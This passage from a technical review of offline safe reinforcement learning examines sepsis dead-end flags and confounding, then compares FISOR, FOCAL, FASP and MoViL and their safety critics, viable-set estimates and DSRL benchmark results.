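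The worst-case average probably contributed little to this gain. If a treatment leads to death with probability p and survival otherwise, the exact average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is −p/α, or −1 once p reaches α. With α = 0.1, a 5% risk scores −0.5 and every risk of 10% or more scores −1. An exact score would make the alarm go off sooner, but it would rank patients no better than p does. The better ranking must come from how the networks learned, for instance because they underestimated the risk of death less.

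The penalty on rare treatments can make an unusual but good one look deadly, because a lower score here means a higher estimated risk of death. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) cautions that an unsupported treatment, meaning one that doctors rarely gave, is not necessarily unsafe.

### Whether the flagged treatments did harm

Doctors choose treatments partly based on information missing from the database, such as how a patient looks and responds at the bedside. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them look worse. Doctors give those 50 a high dose of vasopressor and 20 die, whereas 25 would have died without it. The other 50 get no vasopressor and 5 die. The records show 40% mortality with the drug and 10% without it. A learner would score the high dose at −0.4, low enough for a red flag, although the drug saved five lives. Statisticians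 call this confounding. Adding more patients would not remove it if their records lacked the same information.

Confounding could also explain the pattern around the first flag. Doctors increase doses when they notice a patient getting worse, and the patient's estimated value falls at about the same time. The state network takes the previous treatment as an input, so a flag may partly reflect the doctors' judgment that the patient was getting worse.

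Decisions to stop treatment cause a related problem. Fatemi and colleagues count a patient as dead at the last record before an imminent death, even when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks for treatment to end. The 44 variables do not include such decisions. The researchers print chart notes for three patients who died, and they interpret the notes they discuss as confirmation that dead-ends exist. In one case, the family asked for comfort care only, and the patient died shortly afterwards. In another, staff planned to remove the breathing tube and switch to comfort care. These patients may well have been beyond help. But if doctors always stop treatment in some state, every recorded patient in that state dies, and the log cannot show what further treatment would have done. The inattentive driver's log has the same gap, because the driver coasted on every visit to (2, 2).

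Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had very similar scores before the first flag, both on the researchers' own measures and on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. They say this rejects the argument that the two groups were inherently different. The similarity makes a large difference in recorded severity unlikely, but the groups could still differ in ways nobody recorded. The researchers had also lined up the patients at the moment their values crossed the same thresholds, which by itself makes the earlier values more alike. They also reply that value functions take account of long-term consequences, unlike a prediction of the immediate outcome. That is true, but a long-term estimate learned from confounded choices is still confounded.

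Elsewhere they are more cautious, describing the work as a proof of concept, warning against reading red flags as exact dead-ends, and leaving the causal questions to further work. Killian and colleagues state that they make no causal claims about the effect of any treatment.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a confounded result can look. Rhee used the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to train a policy for choosing drugs that prevent clots. The policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on a score based mainly on disability after three months (p = 0.0002). A standard check suggested that only very strong unrecorded confounding could account for this advantage. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcomes from their condition before treatment and scored the policy only on the difference from that prediction. The advantage fell to 0.0025,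 which chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). This correction works only for severity that the registry recorded, and the sepsis flags can also be confounded by unrecorded severity.

### What a prospective study would have to show

Neither sepsis study changed a flagged treatment and observed the result. A simulator fitted to the same records cannot replace that experiment, because it can reproduce their confounding. This limit applies to the simulated sepsis environment that *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds from MIMIC-III. Testing on held-out patients cannot replace the experiment either, since it checks predictions under the care doctors actually gave.

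*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends moving from retrospective tests to silent deployment, then to limited decision support and controlled trials. A silent study of dead-ends would compute flags for current patients at other hospitals, using thresholds fixed in advance, and hide the flags from staff. Doctors would record why they chose each treatment and any decision to limit care. The study could show whether flags appear before doctors become concerned and how many false alarms build up over a whole stay, but it could not show that another treatment would have helped.

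That requires a randomised trial. Where doctors consider a flagged treatment and an alternative equally reasonable, the trial would assign one of them at random and compare deaths. A separate trial would show the flags to some clinical teams and not to others, to test whether the warnings improve care. Zhao notes that such studies must also specify when doctors may override the advice and how to analyse those cases. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 27,000 patients, more than the whole 2021 cohort, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%.

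## Finding the largest safe region the data support: FISOR

In robotics, much of the current work on learning safety from recorded data builds on FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024). FISOR uses a fixed log to estimate which states are viable, then trains a single policy to seek reward in those states and limit damage in all others.

FISOR trains the safety critics, the reward critics and the policy in three separate stages. Neither set of critics depends on the policy, so a bad policy cannot corrupt the scores used to train it.

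### Safety critics without a search over actions

The safety stage fits V and Q by minimising two averages over the log:

Loss for V: |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Loss for Q: [ (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) } − Q(s, a) ]²

Zheng and colleagues use the opposite sign convention, in which positive values mean violations. After the sign is flipped, the first loss is the expectile loss from Implicit Q-Learning, and the second is the discounted safety recursion. They set τ to 0.9 and γ to 0.99.

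Like Implicit Q-Learning, FISOR uses V(s′) instead of searching for the highest Q over all actions at s′, so it never scores an unrecorded action during training. As a further precaution, it trains two copies of Q and uses the lower score.

The logs in these experiments record a cost for each step but no distance to failure. Zheng and colleagues therefore set the margin ℓ to +1 for every safe state and −25 for every failure. They chose −25 because the method worked best when the average predicted value was near zero, and they could check that average without running the policy.

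### How a minority of failures can condemn a state

This choice of labels makes the estimate much more conservative than τ = 0.9 suggests. Take a state where a share q of the recorded actions lead to failure, scored −25, and the rest are safe, scored +1. Leaving the discount aside, an exact fit gives

V = (0.9 − 3.4q) / (0.9 − 0.8q)

This turns negative once q exceeds 0.9/3.4, or about 0.265. The expectile loss gives safe actions nine times the weight of failing ones, but a failure is 25 times as far from zero. With failures scored −1 instead, the sign would not change until q reached 0.9:

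| Share of recorded actions that fail | V, failures scored −25 | V, failures scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.68 | +0.98 |
| 25% | +0.07 | +0.93 |
| 30% | −0.18 | +0.91 |
| 50% | −1.60 | +0.80 |
| 90% | −12.00 | 0.00 |

If half the recorded drivers at (2, 2) brake to a stop and half coast into the wall, that state gets a value of −1.6. This is a false alarm, since the recorded braking avoids the wall. The error also spreads to earlier states. Coasting at (4, 2) leads to (2, 2), so it scores about −1.57 and looks unsafe too. The estimated region therefore depends on how reckless the recorded drivers were as well as on what the cart can do. In a real task, the same state rarely occurs twice, so q is roughly the share of failing actions among similar states.

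A large failure label does offset some of the discount's optimism. A state k steps from an unavoidable failure has a discounted value of 1 − 26 · 0.99^k, which stays negative for up to 324 steps before the failure. With a label of −1, the value would turn positive beyond 68 steps, so earlier doomed states would look safe.

Raising τ makes the estimate less conservative. With failures at −25, raising τ to 0.99 would move the threshold from 26.5% to about 80%. In a small navigation task with two hazards, Zheng and colleagues found that lowering τ shrank the estimated region. They consider this acceptable because a region that is too small still favours safe policies.

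### Reward inside the region, least violation outside it

The reward critics, Q_r and V_r, come from ordinary Implicit Q-Learning on the same log. The final stage then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, each with a weight w:

- If V(s) ≥ 0 and Q(s, a) ≥ 0, w = exp(3 · [Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s)]).
- If V(s) ≥ 0 and Q(s, a) < 0, w = 0.
- If V(s) < 0, w = exp(5 · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

In a state judged viable, the policy learns the more rewarding of the actions judged safe. In other states, it ignores reward and learns the actions with the best safety scores. FISOR has no separate backup controller because the same policy learns this fallback behavior.

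The third rule also limits the harm from a false alarm. At (2, 2), with V = −1.6, braking scores 2.6 above V and coasting 23.4 below it. The formula gives braking a weight of about 440,000, which FISOR cuts to its cap of 150, and gives coasting a weight of almost zero. The policy still learns to brake, but it can't use reward to choose among safe actions.

The policy is a diffusion model, a network that generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Training adds noise z to a recorded action and teaches the network z_θ to predict that noise. The loss is w · ‖z − z_θ‖², so actions with higher weights count for more. Zheng and colleagues prove that a network that minimized this loss exactly would generate actions in proportion to their frequency in the log times w. A diffusion model can represent several good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left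 or on the right. A policy that outputs one bell curve might center it between the two, on the obstacle.

At run time, the policy generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the highest Q. It does this even in states judged viable, which reduces its reward somewhat.

Separate training also has a drawback. The reward critics learn from both safe and unsafe runs, so they can value an action for later rewards that the policy may not collect. For example, if a shortcut runs through a hazard, the critics give a high value to the road leading to it. The policy might take that road, avoid the hazard, and end up with less reward than a detour would have brought.

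### The DSRL benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL, a benchmark introduced by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL contains more than 75,000 recorded runs of 38 tasks in three simulators. In Safety-Gymnasium, robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, or run without exceeding a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, robots run or circle inside a boundary. MetaDrive simulates driving in traffic.

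Liu and colleagues produced the data by training several safe reinforcement learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooling the runs, and removing many of those with nearly the same reward and cost. The logs therefore mix cautious and reckless behaviour, which gives a safety critic many examples of failure, far more than an operator would have from one careful controller.

The benchmark reports normalised reward and normalised cost. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest total reward recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. Normalised cost is the average total cost of an episode divided by a chosen limit, and a policy counts as safe if the result is at most 1.

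The cost limit matters a great deal when comparing papers. Liu and colleagues average their results over three limits, and *FAWAC* (2024) uses 10, 20 and 40 on the Bullet tasks. Zheng and colleagues use 5 for the Bullet and MetaDrive tasks and 10 for Safety-Gymnasium. On one Bullet task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, plain imitation of the whole log has a normalised cost of 4.9 in Liu and colleagues' paper and 19.5 in the FISOR paper.

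### What FISOR achieved in 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested 26 of the tasks, all with the same settings, using three training runs per task and 20 episodes per run. The table compares FISOR with four of the six methods it was tested against. CDT is a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs, CPQ treats unrecorded actions as unsafe, and TREBI uses a diffusion model to generate whole trajectories. Each pair of numbers is the average reward followed by the average cost.

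| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0 of 26 | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| CDT | 8 | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| CPQ | 13 | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| TREBI | 5 | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |

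FISOR was the only method within the limit on all 26 tasks, and on 20 of them it had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. Some of those wins mean little. On a swimming task, FISOR was the only safe method, but its reward of −0.04 was below that of the worst recorded run. A policy can easily meet a limit by achieving almost nothing. CPQ's reward, for example, was at most 0.08 on all 13 tasks where it was safe.

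The comparison also omits a simple baseline, imitating only the safe runs. Liu and colleagues had found that this baseline met most of their looser limits, though with low rewards.

Zheng and colleagues aim for zero violations, but their results fall short. Average cost rounded to zero on seven tasks, but on the harder of two pushing tasks it was 0.89 of the limit, or about nine units per episode. They point out that training can enforce the safety condition only at states in the log, while the trained policy may visit others.

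They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing the safety value with expected total cost lowered the reward on all eight Bullet tasks and pushed two of them over the limit. The average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03. As they had argued it would, the cost-based score made too many states look unsafe.

Two more tests used six tasks with a simulated car. The first removed the third weighting rule, so the policy learned nothing from states judged doomed. Five of the six tasks went over the limit, and the cost on the harder button-pressing task rose from 0.58 to 6.53. Robots evidently do enter such states, and a policy trained only on viable states cannot get them out. The second test replaced the diffusion model with a single bell curve, which also put five of the six tasks over the limit.

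Training the safety value separately from the policy seems to matter too. Zheng and colleagues adapted an online method that learns a similar safety value together with its policy. On the Bullet tasks, the adapted method's average cost was 17 times the limit, while FISOR's was 0.1 times the limit.

None of these tests shows whether the estimated region matches the true viable set on a benchmark task. Wang and Zhang later checked this on a simulated car and re-tested FISOR on DSRL. Other researchers have compared FISOR with barrier methods.

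### FOCAL: following the critics' slopes

In November 2026, Keswani and colleagues published FOCAL, which keeps FISOR's safety losses and its labels of +1 and −25 but replaces the weighted imitation. They also give a formula for how strongly exponential weights magnify errors in the critics.

Let the estimated advantage of an action, meaning its score minus the state's value, have a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the weight is exp(α · advantage), its variance divided by the square of its mean is

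exp(α²σ²) − 1

FISOR sets α to 5 for states judged doomed. At that value, an error of σ = 0.2 gives the weight a standard deviation of 1.3 times its mean. Doubling the error to 0.4 raises the standard deviation to 7.3 times the mean.

FOCAL instead moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the critic's score. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of this update is at most a constant times the average of σ², so doubling the error quadruples the bound. The constant depends on the policy network and could be large. Their formula for exponential weights also assumes the weights are uncapped, but FISOR caps them. The cap limits the variance but introduces a different error, because all actions whose weights would exceed it get the same weight. In states judged doomed, every action that scores more than about 1 above V reaches the cap, on a scale from −25 to +1.

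FOCAL's policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a recorded action a into a short code, and the decoder turns the state and the code back into an action â. The decoder generates an action in one pass, with no series of noise-removal steps. Training minimises one of two losses, depending on the safety critics:

- If V(s) ≥ 0 and Q(s, a) ≥ 0, the loss is ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â).
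- If V(s) < 0 and Q(s, a) < 0, the loss is ‖a − â‖² − λ_h Q(s, â).

Another term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that random codes decode into plausible actions. The squared distance keeps â near the recorded action, and the second term moves it towards a higher reward or a better safety score. The first loss has no safety term, so raising the reward can move an action slightly past the estimated boundary. Keswani and colleagues bound how far past it an action can move in training, but the bound does not cover the actions generated at run time. Both losses also use critic scores for â, an action that may not be in the log, whereas FISOR's training avoids such scores.

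FOCAL discards transitions on which V and Q have opposite signs. It treats a safe action in a state judged doomed as a contradiction caused by network error, but the example at (2, 2) shows that this can happen even with an exact fit. V is −1.6 there and braking scores +1, so FOCAL would discard the braking runs and train on the runs in which drivers coasted into the wall. FISOR would give braking the maximum weight. On the one task where Keswani and colleagues measured their share, such transitions made up less than 5% of each training batch, and discarding them made little difference. The share could be higher in a log with more failures near the boundary.

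### How FOCAL chooses an action

At run time, FOCAL draws 16 random codes from a bell curve whose width is the state's safety value V(s), limited to between 0.1 and 1. A state with no failure in reach gets the full width and so a varied set of actions, while a state near or outside the boundary gets actions close to the most typical one. FOCAL discards candidates with a negative Q and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the highest Q. This leaves more room for reward than FISOR's rule of always taking the safest candidate.

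Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive width with three fixed widths on four tasks. On one task, where a car has to reach a goal, all three fixed widths exceeded the cost limit, with costs from 1.36 to 1.63, while the adaptive width had a cost of 0.80. A narrower width was not always safer. On a drone-flying task, the cost was 1.33 at a fixed width of 0.1 and 0.80 at a width of 1.

They used the same 26-task format and limits as FISOR, with two running tasks in place of the two pushing tasks:

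| Tasks | FISOR reward / cost | FOCAL reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

Both methods kept their average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks, and FOCAL had the higher reward on 16. In the driving tasks, though, FOCAL's cost was almost three times FISOR's for about the same reward. An average within the limit can also include unsafe training runs. On the harder goal-reaching task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. By the same reasoning, at least one of FISOR's runs exceeded it on the easier version.

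An experiment that changed only the training rule gave some support to the variance argument. On two tasks, a version of FOCAL with capped exponential weights repeatedly exceeded the cost limit during training, while the standard version stayed below it. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whose code FOCAL builds on, provides a less direct comparison. Its method also generates actions in one pass and uses exponential weights, but it limits expected cost instead of learning which states are viable. Its average cost exceeded the limit in Safety-Gymnasium and MetaDrive.

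FOCAL's clearest gain over FISOR is speed. On a walking task, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, including simulation time. At about 18 milliseconds per step, FISOR would be too slow for a robot that needs a new command every 10 milliseconds.

### What the safety critics still miss

Keswani and colleagues also compared the critics' judgements with what happened later in each episode. On three tasks, the critics had rated the action safe at between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. Some of these may not strictly be false safes, because the action may have left a way to avoid the violation that the policy then failed to take.

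False alarms were also common. Across five tasks, the critics rated the executed action unsafe on 9% to 32% of the steps that were not followed by a violation. FOCAL executes an action rated unsafe only when all 16 candidates have a negative Q, so it was often in fallback mode when no violation followed.

Less data near the boundary makes the policy more conservative. Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL on the 20% of runs with the lowest cost for three of the speed-limit tasks. It had no violations, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on one task and from 0.81 to 0.46 on another. Even these runs contained some violations, so the test does not show how FOCAL would perform with a log that has none. When trained on a random quarter of the runs, FISOR and FOCAL both kept their cost within the limit on four tasks, though FISOR's rose from 0.03 to 0.67 on one and FOCAL's rose from zero to 0.53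 on another.

### FASP: training on invented actions

FISOR and FOCAL do not train their safety critics on unrecorded actions, so the scores of those actions can be too high or too low. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, try to make those scores pessimistic. Their method, FASP, generates artificial state-action pairs and trains the critics to predict a high cost and a low reward for them.

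A conditional variational autoencoder first learns to reproduce the recorded pairs, given the cost still to come in the run and a score for how soon a failure follows. FASP then uses the network to generate pairs with values of these two inputs outside the recorded range. It treats generated pairs that the network reproduces poorly as out-of-distribution, and a classifier also picks out those that look unsafe. During training, a penalty pushes the average cost estimate for all these pairs above one threshold and their average reward estimate below another.

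This fills a gap left by the expectile loss, but only for actions that the generator produces. It also penalises good rescues that are missing from the data as if they were dangerous, which could rule out a backup controller's only way to avoid a failure.

The failure score comes directly from the recorded runs. If a run fails t steps after an action, the action's score is 0.95^t. FASP labels the action unsafe when its score exceeds 0.5, which covers a window of 14 steps. The label therefore depends on what the recorded driver did next, even if the driver could have avoided the failure. If a driver brakes at (2, 2) and then coasts into the wall, the braking is labeled unsafe. FISOR can avoid this mistake by stitching runs together, if another run stops safely from the state the braking leads to.

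Tao and colleagues varied the threshold to change how many future steps the labels cover. On a task where a car drives in a circle, a one-step window gave a reward of 1.03 and a cost of 2.40. A 14-step window gave a reward of 0.67 and a cost of 0.02, and a 32-step window gave a reward of 0.53 and a cost of zero. On a speed-limit task, the 32-step window reduced the reward to zero as well.

On nine tasks, FASP averaged a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.08, while FISOR averaged 0.48 and 0.25. Nearly all of FISOR's cost came from one task with a running four-legged robot, where Tao and colleagues report a cost of 2.31 and Zheng and colleagues had measured 0.03. This large gap suggests that the two teams ran FISOR differently, so FASP's lower average cost is weak evidence that its penalties make a policy safer.

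## Learning nested safe sets instead of a discounted value

FISOR and FOCAL classify a state as safe if its discounted safety score is positive, so a state from which failure is unavoidable can look safe if the failure is far enough away. At γ = 0.99, this happens when failure is more than 324 steps away with FISOR's failure label of −25, or more than 68 steps away with a label of −1.

An engineer can extend that horizon by making the failure label more negative or by raising γ, but both have drawbacks. At γ = 0.99, reaching 1,000 steps takes a failure label of about −23,000. With FISOR's expectile loss, a state would then look doomed if more than about one recorded action in 2,600 led to failure. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to more than 3,200 steps, but each pass of the recursion is then guaranteed to remove only 0.1% of the remaining error, instead of 1%.

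### Operators that keep the sign exact

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) recognized this error when they proposed an early discounted score of this kind in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. They pointed out that no single threshold on the score gives the exact set of doomed states, and offered two thresholds that bracket it. The first is zero. Every state that scores below it is doomed, but some doomed states score higher. The second threshold catches those too, but also flags some safe states. Calculating it requires a limit on how long the worst moment can take to arrive. If that limit is 100 steps, γ is 0.99 and the largest margin is 1, a state has to score above 0.63 to count as safe.

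A different recursion avoids the problem by discounting the future score towards zero:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ · max over a of V(s′) }

Multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign, so a state from which failure is unavoidable keeps a negative score however distant the failure is. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) introduced a continuous-time score of this type. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) built discounted scores with an exact threshold for tasks in which the system must also reach a target. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) then proved that the corresponding recursion is a contraction, so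 applying it repeatedly converges to its only solution, which has the correct sign.

The table compares exact scores at γ = 0.99:

| State | Usual discount, labels +1 and −1 | Usual discount, labels +1 and −25 | Discount towards zero, labels +1 and −25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in 10 steps | −0.81 | −22.51 | −22.61 |
| Fails in 100 steps | +0.27 | −8.52 | −9.15 |
| Fails in 400 steps | +0.96 | +0.53 | −0.45 |
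| Fails in 1,000 steps | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.001 |
| Never has to fail | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The last column has the right sign in every row, but its values in the bottom two rows are almost equal. Viable states score exactly zero because discounting shrinks even a large safety margin to zero over an infinite horizon. For the cart at rest at (1, 0), the equation becomes V = min{0.5, γV}, whose only solution is 0. A network then has to distinguish 0 from −0.001, much the same difficulty that Zheng and colleagues found with total cost. Wang and Zhang make the related objection that fitting errors can easily flip the sign of such small values.

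*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a path by how soon it reaches a known safe region, giving βᵗ if it arrives safely after t steps and 0 if it never does. The very small nonzero scores therefore go to safe paths that arrive late, rather than to unsafe paths. With β = 0.95, an arrival after 100 steps scores only 0.006. An engineer can set the threshold slightly above zero and accept some false alarms, in which slow but safe paths are flagged as unsafe.

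El-Hajj and colleagues' learning algorithm, fitted value iteration (FVI), also can't learn from recorded trajectories alone, because it needs a known model of the system. For each sampled state, it uses the model to simulate every control from a finite list for a tenth of a second, then trains a network on the best result. They found that the learned boundary closely matched a grid solution for a simulated car. They leave open whether training always converges, because fitting a network at each pass can undo the contraction.

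Other researchers drop the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards in time over a limited horizon, so it doesn't need a discount. *Contract2Reach* (2026) also works backwards in time, and gets its contraction from how it divides the undiscounted equation into steps.

### Removing doomed states layer by layer

Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), which Wang and Zhang published in November 2026, works backwards using only recorded transitions. It replaces the score with a series of sets. K₀ contains every state that is acceptable now, and each later set keeps only the states that can stay inside the one before:

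Kₖ₊₁ = { s in Kₖ : some action leads from s into Kₖ }

Kₖ therefore contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least k more steps. In the cart example, (1, 2) is in K₀ but not in K₁. The state (3, 3) leads at best to (1, 2), so it drops out at K₂, and (6, 4) drops out at K₃ in the same way. The state (2, 2) stays in every set.

A state is either in a set or out of it, so the training signal is as strong for a failure 300 steps away as for one 3 steps away. The number of layers now limits the horizon. On the DSRL benchmark, MoViL uses at most 100 layers, and fewer if the set almost stops shrinking before then. Even with a perfect fit, its safe set would include states where failure is unavoidable but the best policy can delay it for more than 100 steps. This horizon is shorter than the 324 steps that FISOR's discount allows.

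### Deciding membership from recorded actions

A log contains only some of the possible actions, so MoViL estimates how often the recorded ones work. For each transition, the target Y is 1 if no violation occurs and the next state belongs to the previous learned set. Otherwise it is 0. A network H is then fitted by minimising the average of

−[ τ Y log H(s) + (1 − τ)(1 − Y) log(1 − H(s)) ]

This is cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, with extra weight on successes. At the chosen τ of 0.995, a success counts 199 times as much as a failure. If a share p of the recorded actions at a state succeeds, an exact fit gives

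H = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

For p = 0.1, H is 0.957. The weighting gives rare rescues more influence on the network's training, but it also makes the output overstate how often they occur. MoViL corrects this by subtracting log(τ/(1 − τ)), about 5.29, from the log-odds of H, which turns 0.957 back into 0.1. It makes a further small correction using runs held back from training.

A state stays in the set if its calibrated share is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. With an exact fit, MoViL removes a state only when more than 90% of its recorded actions fail, whereas FISOR removes it when more than about 26% fail. If half the recorded drivers at (2, 2) brake to a stop, FISOR gives the state a value of −1.6 and wrongly removes it, while MoViL keeps it. If only one driver in twenty brakes, MoViL also wrongly removes the state.

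Small shares do not multiply across layers. Suppose the cart needs five correct moves in a row, and at each step one recorded driver in ten makes the correct move. Only one driver in 100,000 would make all five, but the share at each layer is still 0.1, and every layer keeps the state. MoViL can therefore combine moves from different drivers into a rescue that no single driver completed.

A viable state that is wrongly removed never returns, and earlier states that relied on it may be removed too, whereas a doomed state kept by mistake can still be removed later. To guard against wrongly removing viable states, MoViL keeps s in the learned Kₖ, regardless of the network's output, if a recorded run continued from s for at least k steps without a violation.

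### What the two theorems guarantee

Wang and Zhang's first theorem is that the exact sets shrink to the viable set itself if K₀ is closed, the available actions form a closed and bounded set, and the results of actions change continuously with the state and action.

A state that can stay safe forever can stay safe for k steps, so it belongs to every Kₖ. The converse needs the assumptions. Without them, a state could have infinitely many actions, where action n delays the crash by n steps but none prevents it. That state would belong to every Kₖ even though a crash is inevitable. Under the assumptions, at a state that belongs to every Kₖ, the actions that lead into Kₖ form a closed and bounded set that shrinks as k grows but is never empty. These sets therefore have an action in common, which leads to another state that belongs to every Kₖ. Repeating the argument from each new state gives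 a sequence of actions that stays safe forever.

The second theorem concerns the learned sets and assumes that each action has one definite result. Let C be a region in which the behaviour policy, at every state, has a probability of at least α of making a safe move that stays in C. Suppose the calibrated share is never too high by more than ε₊ or too low by more than ε₋. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

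then every learned set contains all of C and no state outside the true Kₖ.

The proof is by induction over the layers. A state in C has a true share of at least α, so its estimate is at least p_min and the state stays in the set. A state that cannot remain safe for k steps has no action leading into the previous set, so its true share is zero. Its estimate is then at most ε₊, which is below p_min, so the state drops out.

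The main weakness is that the error bounds must hold at every state in the previous learned set, including states that the log does not cover, where nobody can check them. The share α can also be tiny near the boundary of the viable set, where perhaps only full braking works. Noise breaks the theorem and can let unsafe states into the learned set. If every action at some state survives 15% of the time by luck, the state passes the 10% threshold even though no policy is safe there.

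### The action check and its fallback

MoViL's task policy imitates the highest-reward fifth of the recorded runs whose total cost is at most 10. Two more networks estimate the probability that a proposed action avoids a violation and leads into the learned set. If the lower estimate is at least 0.99, the action goes ahead.

Otherwise, the fallback adds random noise to the proposed action to produce nine alternatives, then executes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost. A separate critic predicts the cost of taking each action and then following the behaviour policy, so it can rank a viable next state below a doomed one. Suppose braking leads to a state where 90% of recorded drivers crash two steps later, although a good driver would not, while coasting leads to a certain crash in ten steps. With MoViL's cost discount of 0.95, braking has a predicted cost of 0.81 and coasting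 0.60, so the fallback coasts. The ten candidates may also be too similar to include the action needed, such as full braking when the policy proposes coasting.

### A test against a known safe set

Wang and Zhang first tested the learned sets on a Dubins car, a simulated car that moves at constant speed and is controlled only by steering. It had to avoid a round obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so they could compute the true viable set on a grid. MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 transitions, while FVI used the equations of motion. The table shows averages over three training runs. Overlap is the area that the learned and true sets share, divided by the area that either covers.

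| Method | Overlap | Doomed states judged safe | Viable states judged unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL had the best overlap and nearly matched a method that was given the car's dynamics, in about a sixty-fifth of the time. But it also had the most false safes (unsafe states labeled safe), the error that matters most for a safety filter, while FISOR had none.

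Wang and Zhang link FISOR's false alarms to its inexact zero threshold, but discounting cannot explain them because it only raises scores. The false alarms more likely arise because FISOR treats states with some failing actions more harshly, and part of MoViL's advantage may come from its more lenient settings.

The test also doesn't involve distant failures. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 1 and the obstacle has a radius of 0.8, so a car heading straight for the centre can still escape from a distance of about 1.5. From just inside that distance, it crashes after about one second, or ten steps, and discounting does almost no harm over so few steps. The ten-step figure fits the reported results, in which MoViL's accuracy levelled off at around layer 10.

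The data also suited the second theorem unusually well. The recorded steering was random and included some extreme left and right actions, so the log contained hard turns even near the boundary of the viable set, where only a hard turn works. A log of ordinary driving would contain few hard turns.

### Results on 17 benchmark tasks

Wang and Zhang then used the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine MetaDrive tasks from DSRL, with a cost limit of 10 and three training runs per task. The table shows MoViL and three of the six methods they compared it with. GSCO is a 2026 method that limits how far a policy's actions drift from the data, and LSPC is the expected-cost method whose code FOCAL builds on. Each pair of numbers gives the average reward and cost.

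| Method | Tasks within the limit | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 17 of 17 | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 |
| GSCO | 17 | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.15 |
| FISOR | 16 | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| LSPC | 9 | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 1.09 |

MoViL earned more reward than FISOR on 16 tasks. Among the methods that met the limit, it earned or tied for the highest reward on nine.

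FISOR's one failure contradicts Zheng and colleagues' finding that it meets the limit on every task. On an easy road in dense traffic, they measured a cost of 0.25 times the limit of 5, or about 1.3 units per episode. Wang and Zhang measured 1.26 times a limit of 10, or about 12.6 units. In the same units, FISOR's average cost on each group of tasks was about three times as high in Wang and Zhang's runs as in Zheng and colleagues', while its reward was similar. For the four-legged running robot, Wang and Zhang measured a cost of 7.6 units, compared with about 0.15 in the original results. Tao and colleagues had also measured a much higher cost on that robot. FISOR therefore seems less certain to meet every limit than its original results suggest, though differences in code or in the few training runs could explain the higher costs.

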